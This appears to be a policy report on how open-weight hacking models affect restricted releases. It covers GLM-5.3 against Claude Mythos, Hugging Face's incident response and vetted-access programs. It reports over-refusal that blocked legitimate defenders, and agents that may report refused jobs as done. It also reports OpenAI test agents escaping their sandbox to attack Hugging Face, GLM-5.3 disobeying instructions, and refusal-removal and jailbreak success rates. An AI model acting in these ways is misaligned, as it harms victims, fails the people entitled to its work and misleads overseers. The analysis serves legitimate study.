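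OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI found still held, an open-weight model would match Astra between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. The lag may not hold, because all the hosted models that AISI matched with open-weight ones came out before the jumps of April 2026. Defenders who plan around the later date would take a considerable risk.

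## GLM-5.3 and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was too good at hacking. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which builds working exploits almost as often. This is one of the most direct tests of whether withholding a model protects anyone, because the restriction has a clear start and a fairly clear end, and Anthropic has published some figures on what defenders did in between.

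### Five months, more or less

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model. Eleven other organizations took part at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar models to spread and wanted the owners of important software to fix such flaws first.

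| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, with about 50 partners |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more organizations |
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 16 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights |
| About August 28 | Z.ai publishes the weights |
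| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its comparison with Mythos Preview |

The head start lasted just over 20 weeks, though in early May Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it was disappearing faster than expected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated company network in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three, which is no real difference. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so attackers could benefit from it only to the extent that OpenAI's restrictions failed.

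In June the worry was about GLM-5.2. SecureWorld's *Alert* said it had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but that claim rested on a narrow test. GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview in CAISI's test of exploit building.

Anthropic's restriction mattered mostly for turning flaws into working attacks, which is a different skill from finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit building. The evidence for a similar advance in finding bugs is weaker. Researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and the security firm Aisle said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests. Anthropic concedes that public models can find large numbers of flaws.

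The Commerce Department's order of June 12 added a government restriction to the company's own. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later, according to CAISI. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) is consistent with that date, since it said on June 25 that the model had come out the previous week. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model from February, and was no replacement for Mythos 5, so the timing is less embarrassing for the order than it looks. Unless the government exempts foreign defenders, a limit on foreign access also shuts them out along with foreign attackers.

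### How close GLM-5.3 came

ExploitBench is the most useful test here because it distinguishes partial progress from a complete exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced complete exploits for 21 of the test's 41 flaws. No other model had produced one under the same conditions, although one model did so for two flaws with a proprietary harness. Kimi K3 still had no complete exploits in July.

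GLM-5.3 has plenty. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the figures from both Anthropic's comparison and CAISI's assessment.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Compared with | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410, Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6%, Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100%, best US score | CAISI |
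| ExploitGym, another test of building exploits | 9.4% | 44.4%, best US score | CAISI |

Anthropic's ExploitBench result is success in 12.2% of attempts against 13.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result doesn't show how many different flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit. With ten attempts per flaw, fifty successes could come from five flaws exploited every time or many more exploited occasionally.

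The test on open-source programs is much weaker evidence. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero on it, which Anthropic takes as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. But if each model had one try at each of the 100 tasks, two equally good models would differ by four to zero by chance about one time in eight.

In a less formal trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

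CAISI's results for GLM-5.3 look far worse than Anthropic's, which Vonk attributes to scoring. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. That explains some of the difference, but the larger reason is surely that Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best American models it had in September. GLM-5.3 can be nearly equal to the April model and still be far behind the September ones. CAISI's overall estimate that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind fits Anthropic's result fairly well, because four months before the end of August is the end of April.

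(Nobody should compare GLM-5.3's 61.1% with the 57.2% that Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's July assessment, unless CAISI counted the same way both times.)

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Barry's index gives six to seven months, about the top of the range AISI found for earlier open-weight models. Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model still trails the leaders. Irregular first saw similar progress in hosted models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so by that measure the lag is about eight months. GLM-5.3 may therefore be closer to the leaders at building a single exploit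 than at carrying out a long attack. GLM-5.2 was likewise closer to them on short tasks.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### The newer Mythos

By August, Anthropic was restricting a newer model, Mythos 5, and Z.ai's own scores show a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and that model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored below both on ExploitBench.

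Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more filters, so if Z.ai tested the version that ordinary customers get, those filters may have lowered its scores. GLM-5.3's win on CyberGym would then mean little, and its loss on ExploitBench would understate how far ahead Mythos 5 is.

Protective value depends on the best alternative an attacker has. The rate of complete exploits is a rough stand-in for *h* and *o*. Before late August, an attacker shut out of Mythos Preview lost access to a model that succeeded in 13.7% of attempts, and Kimi K3 was no substitute because it had never succeeded. After late August, being shut out lowered the attacker's success rate by 1.5 percentage points. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore protects almost nobody now, but withholding Mythos 5 still denies attackers something they can't download. A policy of restricting the best model can keep working even though each restriction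 eventually loses its value, as long as new hosted models keep arriving ahead of the open ones.

### Answers from memory

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes cheated. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two sets of tests, separate from the 13 attacks. In one, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code from its training, which no rule forbade. Recalling the original helps because any difference from it is a clue to the planted flaw. In the other set, Irregular forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway.

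Memorization probably doesn't weaken the comparison with Mythos Preview much, because Irregular had seen hosted models use memorized code too, so it affects scores on both sides. The flaws in ExploitBench are already public, and any recent model may have trained on descriptions of them. Memorization can't explain the browser trial, though, because nobody had published those flaws.

Remembered code would also help a real attacker whose target runs well-known open-source software. GLM-5.3's failure to follow instructions is more worrying for anyone who wants to use it as an agent. Attackers have less reason to care about this than defenders, who can't be sure the model will stay inside one test network when told to. Irregular advises testing whether it does before giving it more access.

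### What happened to the safeguards

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, although Z.ai had trained it to refuse. By Anthropic's count, the model as released did refuse over 90% of clearly harmful requests. CAISI had found the same pattern in GLM-5.2.

Anthropic tried three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated setting, 50 times each, and they worked in 64%, 92% and 100% of trials. Fasano and colleagues say that none of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. This contrast is a little less impressive on Vonk's account, because two of the three attacks depend on access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. Only the other one compared Claude's training with GLM-5.3's. For an attacker, though, a method fails whether the provider blocks it or the model resists it.

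One of the three was to remove the refusals. Anthropic's altered copy refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests and did as well as the original on science questions. This is useful evidence about a flagship model, which the comparisons by Young and others lacked. But a model can do well on science questions even if its other skills are damaged, so this doesn't show that the altered GLM-5.3 is as good as the original at carrying out a long attack.

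Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing and estimated that a team with practice would need about $1,200. Most people would not need to spend even that, because others put altered copies online within days of the release.

According to Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters, Z.ai had described several layers of protection, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, the downloadable model included only the training.

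### Two weeks of caution

Z.ai announced the model on August 14, let only selected security partners use it, and withheld the weights for about two weeks of testing. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, told Reuters this was the first time a Chinese lab had delayed a release for safety reasons. Z.ai also acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or altered the model once it released the weights.

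*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to stay registered for as long as they want to use the most capable models. The two weeks gave Z.ai time to test the model and strengthen its refusals, but they were far too short to give defenders a head start, since patching just one serious bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average.

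### Interests on both sides

Anthropic sells access to its models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic ends its report on GLM-5.3 by asking governments to test the model's successors, which would suit a company that doesn't publish weights. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, thinks Anthropic's concern can be both genuine and convenient. That seems right, and it makes sense to ask which of the company's findings have to be taken on trust.

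The capability findings mostly don't depend on Anthropic's word alone. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute all found a large improvement, and CAISI's four-month estimate places GLM-5.3 about where Anthropic did. Announcing that a free model nearly equals one whose release Anthropic had restricted would also be an odd way for the company to advertise.

Anthropic's interest shows more in its description of GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards". The report doesn't mention the two-week delay, and the model's refusals worked until somebody removed them. "Without lasting safeguards" would have been fairer, but that describes nearly every open-weight model, so the complaint would be about publishing weights rather than about Z.ai in particular.

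Anthropic was also less consistent than the phrase "restricted release" suggests. On May 22 it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models of this class. The following month it released Fable 5 behind new filters. The filters may have improved that quickly, but competition gave Anthropic a strong incentive to conclude that they had.

Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to those whom a few companies select. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote at the launch. "It must also have an open shield." Z.ai has its own product to promote, but the argument deserves an answer. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the company offered OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws,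 alongside the model, and that maintainers of open-source projects could have a GLM model scan their code. Z.ai says that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

Z.ai's argument is partly right. A small security firm outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview at any price, but it can rent a server and run GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders. The argument is weak because it assumes that defenders mainly need help finding flaws, when by May they were short of people to fix them.

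### What defenders did with the time

The benefit of the restriction is the number of attacks it prevented, which nobody can count. One indirect sign is the number of attacks since it ended. By October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes this as evidence against banning open models. It could equally mean that defenders had used their time well, that attackers hadn't yet caught up with the new model, or that attacks by self-hosted agents are hard to attribute.

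In their first month with Claude Mythos, the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison between Mythos Preview and a public model comes from the Firefox browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The code had changed between versions, and Mozilla may have worked harder the second time, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. Defenders could still achieve a good deal without a restricted model. Anthropic's business customers used Opus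 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

There is no total for how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners fixed, but there is one for the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic's May 22 count of high- and critical-severity flaws in that software, taken six weeks after the launch, falls steeply from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
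| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked, because the maintainers had asked for them.)

Maintainers had therefore patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Across all severity levels, they had patched about 6%, or 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 281 projects, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The Alliance adds that this is less than 1% of everything found. It seems to have divided open-source patches by the partners' 10,000 flaws, which are a separate group. The share is still below 1% when measured against the 23,019 possible flaws that Mythos Preview flagged in open-source code.

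Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports. Several people also have to handle each real flaw before anyone can fix it.

A count from the sixth week is too early to judge the whole head start fairly, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic expected many patches to follow. All 530 serious flaws reported by May 22 reached the 90-day mark by August 20, about a week before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If maintainers met all those deadlines, they would have fixed 530 of the nearly 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated were in its results, or about 14%. Any flaw that Anthropic reported after the end of May was still within its 90 days when the weights came out.

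So the true number of patches by late August is probably at least in the hundreds, and may be well above 530 if Anthropic sped up its reports over the summer. Until May 22, maintainers had fixed about a dozen serious flaws a week. To clear the estimated backlog before the weights appeared, they would have needed to fix more than 270 a week from then on. A longer restriction or more maintainers would have helped.

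Some of the unfixed flaws are more exposed than others. An attacker with GLM-5.3 still has to find a flaw before using it, and may not find the ones Mythos Preview found. But GLM-5.3 can search the same public code, and the attacker needs only one flaw that the maintainers haven't fixed.

### How far the head start reached

Project Glasswing began with some of the world's largest technology companies. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, subject to security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance says they were in more than 15 countries. Only about 200 organizations then had access, and the new ones had it for less than 13 weeks before GLM-5.3 became public.

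Starting with organizations like Microsoft and the Linux Foundation was sensible because a flaw they fix is fixed for everyone who installs the update. Small organizations, such as a dentist's office, benefit indirectly in this way. Choosing 200 small firms at random would have protected far fewer people.

A fix reaches users only if they update, however. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and it would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's developers have patched it, but whether a device receives the patch depends on its manufacturer and owner. SecureWorld quotes a specialist who worries most about equipment such as security cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners often don't know what software it contains and rarely update it.

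The head start may even have made things slightly worse for people who don't update. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and cheap models are now good at turning a known flaw into an exploit. Anthropic gave a known Chrome flaw to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model with 320 billion parameters. It produced a working exploit with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40.

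Patches also don't fix weak passwords or a badly configured network. In May, Anthropic advised ordinary defenders to install updates faster, require a second factor at login, tighten default settings and keep proper logs. A small company could have started on all of this in April without access to Mythos Preview.

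## Hugging Face's defenders turn to a self-hosted model

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a stronger model for finding flaws before an attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face needed help investigating an attack on itself, but the hosted models it tried blocked its requests, so its security team used GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The case supports critics of AI companies' restrictions, who have emphasized it heavily, but on a narrower point than most of them claim.

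### Reading 17,000 log entries

Between July 9 and July 13, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses language models to pick out real warnings from the daily noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models.

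The security team wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. But the log was full of attack commands and malicious code, so the hosted models' safeguards blocked the requests. The disclosure didn't name the models. Fortune (2026) later reported that they were Anthropic's, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, names Claude Opus and Fable.

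Hugging Face says the analysis took hours with GLM-5.2, when it would usually have taken days. On July 27, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary puts the total at about 17,600 actions in 6,280 groups and credits open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, with deciphering most of the code that the intruder had encrypted.

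There is also some outside evidence that the response was good enough. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials on July 20, Hugging Face had already done so. But the company was also replacing credentials as a precaution, so it may have revoked some without knowing that the intruder had them.

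There is little evidence about what GLM-5.2 did badly. "Most" means that some of the code stayed encrypted, but the disclosure gives no error rate and no comparison with another model. Deciphering errors are easy to spot because a wrong answer usually comes out as gibberish. A mistake in the timeline, or a decoy that the model took for real damage, would be much harder to spot. An intruder could also plant instructions in its own logs to mislead any model that reads them, and CAISI's tests showed that GLM-5.2 can be misled this way.

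The disclosure gives no figure for the time lost to blocked requests, so it is unclear how much harm they did. Slow alerts may have done more. The intruder spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day.

### Why the filter blocked the wrong people

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people paste the same attack log into a hosted model, and that ten of them are attackers and the rest are defenders. A filter that checks only the log must either let everyone through or block all 990 defenders along with the attackers. Better training won't help, because both groups submit the same text.

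Real requests include a question or instruction along with the log. An investigator asks what the commands did, while an attacker is more likely to ask for new ones, but an attacker can easily write like an investigator. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into treating the work as legitimate defense. AI companies therefore have good reason to distrust such claims, but this distrust also leads their models to refuse honest defenders.

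*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how much refusals hinder defenders. It tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate.

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Without words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% |
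| With such words | 30.5% |
| Without a claim of authorization | 11.6% |
| With such a claim | 21.8% |
| With both the words and the claim | 50.0% |

Students who said they were on the "blue team" (the defending side) were refused more often. This may be partly because people explain themselves more when a task sounds dangerous. But when the researchers removed the claim and kept the task, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have increased refusals. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, claiming to be a researcher worked better than admitting a harmful purpose, but giving a justification can apparently lead to more refusals than giving none.

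The models refused 34.3% of requests about malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, but none about analyzing logs. Hugging Face still had trouble with logs, probably because its logs contained live attack code, which made them look more like malware than like ordinary records.

These rates are probably a poor guide to current models. The study also counted vague answers as refusals and identified them by matching text patterns. But refusals are still a problem. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

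Refusals do more damage when the defender is using an agent. A person can reword a refused request, but an agent may fail at that step, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could then report the job as complete. If a model refuses 18.9% of requests, and each refusal is independent of the others, only about one in eight jobs that take ten requests will finish without a refusal.

### An ordinary model and an unusual intruder

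Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, with its trained refusals in place. Self-hosting let the team avoid the provider's filter, which doesn't come with a download. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping an open-weight model at hand, but no evidence that defenders need one with refusals removed. They would need one only where the ordinary model refuses, and GLM-5.2 rarely refuses technical work when the request is worded neutrally.

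Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it didn't know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, which were neither jailbroken nor open-weight, had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products to measure their full ability. The models broke out of the test environment and looked for the test's answers. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

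The intruder faced no restrictions because its maker had turned them off, not because a criminal had got around the rules that held back Hugging Face. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the incident is partly evidence for such safeguards.

### Who bears the cost

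Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts security. AsiaOne quotes Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, who sees an "asymmetric disadvantage" when companies restrict legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models. Attackers can pick any tool and spend weeks finding one that works, while defenders have to follow their employer's rules and may discover in the middle of an emergency that a model blocks their requests.

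Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, makes the same case in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He argues that nobody in the middle of an incident can risk relying on tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag the account. His business depends on open models, so he has a stake in the matter. The company was more careful in its disclosure, writing that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

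If hosted models block both attackers and defenders, the defenders' disadvantage is smaller than it sounds, because both sides can switch to the same open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. Defenders are worse off only if they are less able to run it or lose time that attackers don't. Both problems are common but not inevitable.

How much a restriction protects also depends on the task. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. He seems to be right about reading attack logs. GLM-5.2 can do it, so blocking the request denies an attacker very little but delays a defender by hours. As of July, he was wrong about building new exploits, because GLM-5.2 was far behind the best hosted models at that. A sensible filter would be much looser about explaining attacks than about creating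 them, even though the boundary is blurry.

### Vetted access as the remedy

AI companies' main answer is to check who is asking. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told Reuters that the companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of abandoning safeguards. Vetting tells a company something about the sender and so reduces the share of attackers among the people allowed to submit an attack log, but it doesn't make the log itself any easier to classify.

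Both companies had such programs before the intrusion. In June, OpenAI was offering approved customers fewer refusals for defensive work. Hugging Face joined that program only after OpenAI's models had broken in. The programs have since grown, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to its program, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Target for a decision |
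|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | Testing critical infrastructure | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | None stated |
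| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security testing and research | None stated |

The lowest tiers are not especially hard to qualify for. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work. Only a small group first got Mythos 5, but all of Anthropic's tiers now include recent Mythos models. OpenAI is stricter about its newest models. In Daybreak Blue, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards, and defenders get fewer refusals only on older models such as GPT-6 Sol.

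Daybreak Blue would probably have solved Hugging Face's problem, but it came four weeks too late. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced it on August 10 and conceded that the company's safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Blue removes the filters around the model but not its trained refusals. On a test of high-risk requests, such as bypassing a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters and 2.0% without them, while the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test didn't cover reading logs, and investigators seldom need to write a new exploit, so Blue is probably more useful to them than its score suggests.

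Anthropic may turn down organizations, including some defenders, if it can't verify them, if they operate where a government could compel access, or if they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that two companies now decide who gets the best tools and earn money from the arrangement.

Vetted access also doesn't address confidentiality. Anthropic requires most members of its program to let it retain their data, and Daybreak approval doesn't exempt customers from retention. Hugging Face was trying to find out which credentials the intruder had touched, so it could hardly have removed them all before sharing the logs. With GLM-5.2, the logs never left Hugging Face's systems.

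### What happens during an emergency

In mid-July, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday, July 13, the answer could have come as late as Wednesday. Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday, after analyzing the logs. Anthropic's target rose to seven business days in October before returning to two days for Defense Access. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

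Neither company's application instructions offer a faster route for an organization already under attack. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its program within about a day of realizing that its own models were responsible, but few victims will be able to give a provider such a strong reason to act quickly.

An organization that applies in advance is in a much better position. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an administrator still has to switch on the access after approval, but the new settings take only 10 to 15 minutes to apply. The organization should also test its access, because both companies warn that some legitimate requests may still fail.

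Defenders should also have a fallback in case they lose access to a hosted model. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes having Daybreak Blue for more than a month, losing it through a fault that OpenAI confirmed, and then failing the new eligibility check. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another user says they passed the identity check but still couldn't get access, although Anthropic had approved them instantly. These two complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a provider can take away a defender's access at a bad moment, which can't happen with a downloaded model.

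Hugging Face advises choosing a capable model, testing it and having it ready to run before anything goes wrong. This is easier for a company with plenty of AI hardware. In a comment under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a model that fits on a gaming graphics card would be enough for a smaller team. Another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers could run GLM-5.2. Together, the four have 512 GB of memory, enough for a compressed copy of the model, but it is unclear whether they could process 17,000 log entries in time.

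Many small organizations will have neither the machines to run a model nor an approved account, and will call a security firm. That firm needs approval to work on clients' systems. Anthropic's program covers only a member's own systems by default, and client work requires a second application, which takes about a week. OpenAI bars firms from using ordinary Daybreak access for customers and runs a separate program for partners. It has also announced more than 35 partner products and services, and a pilot with MS-ISAC, which supports thousands of American public bodies, including hospitals, schools and water utilities. This is probably the most promising part of the remedy, because one approved firm can serve hundreds of clients that would never apply themselves, provided it has approval before they call.

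## Which models attackers have used

Hugging Face's defenders used a self-hosted model because hosted ones blocked their work. Attackers can also host their own model and can choose a copy with its refusals removed. If such copies had made company restrictions pointless, attackers would probably be switching to them from hosted models.

The public record shows only part of that shift. Some attackers use open-weight models, often without removing the refusals, while others work hard to keep using Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. In the clearest case of an attack by local agents with refusals removed, the operator had tried hosted models first and settled for something weaker.

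### 289 reported attacks

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, collects published reports of attacks in which hackers used AI or credibly may have. His dataset, *AI Hacking Incidents*, had 289 entries from the start of 2023 to November 17, 2026. Each entry covers one operation and includes a grade for the evidence that AI played a part.

| Grade | Evidence required | Attacks |
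|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it, for example from the way someone wrote the code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand | 33 |

The number of entries rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. AI did none of the attack work in the 2024 cases, but it did at least some of it with a degree of independence in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, so most depend on one organization's account. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) admits that he has missed some attacks and got others wrong.

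The entries name a model in 119 cases, but the headline figures don't break these down by how the attacker reached the model. The entries' web addresses allow a partial count for the early years. Of the 46 entries dated before March 2025, 14 have the name of a model or AI service in their address. Ten name ChatGPT, one names Gemini and three name the cloud platforms through which Amazon and Microsoft rent out models. All 14 involve hosted services, and none names a refusal-removed model. This is to be expected, because open-weight models were poor agents in that period, and it doesn't show what attackers chose in 2026.

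Local models do not necessarily account for the 170 entries without a named model. At least 21 of the 46 early entries involve faked voices, faces or pictures, and a chat model's refusals have little to do with those. The dataset still can't rule out heavy local use, because even if all 119 named models were hosted, that would establish hosted use in only 41% of the reported attacks.

Miessler also keeps an index of 154 open-source agent harnesses built for hacking. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and seven of those are linked to confirmed breaches. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) also describes such harnesses as software that anyone can download, and found the autonomous style of attack among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Many harnesses accept more than one model, so an attacker who already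 has one can switch models with fairly little work. If attackers stay with hosted models, the work of rebuilding their tools is probably not the main reason.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

Prompt logs are better evidence than news reports because they contain the attacker's requests and the model's answers. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, collected such logs from attackers' machines. In August 2026, *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) described three main uses: writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale and searching for software flaws.

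The companies' safeguards did little to stop this. Most attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated tricks, and Talos found the same weakness across models and platforms. When a model refused one attacker's task, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed it. Another attacker was preparing to flood websites with traffic when a model resisted, but already had the tools ready.

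Attackers have no reason to leave a hosted model that already does what they ask, so they may stay with hosted models just because the restrictions are easy to get past. Their staying doesn't prove that the restrictions work or that local models are poor.

Talos studied only cloud tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so its logs can't show how many attackers run models on their own hardware. The study probably also makes the hosted models' safeguards look weaker than they are, because attackers who got help would keep coming back and leave longer logs than those who were refused and soon gave up.

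Biasini found that the results depended heavily on the attacker's skill. Novices produced malicious programs that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them much. Experts used the same kinds of tools to produce sophisticated software. Knowing what to ask for may therefore help an attacker more than changing models.

### Four attacks from late 2026

Investigators have described several recent attacks in enough detail to compare the models, though rarely in enough detail to answer every question about them.

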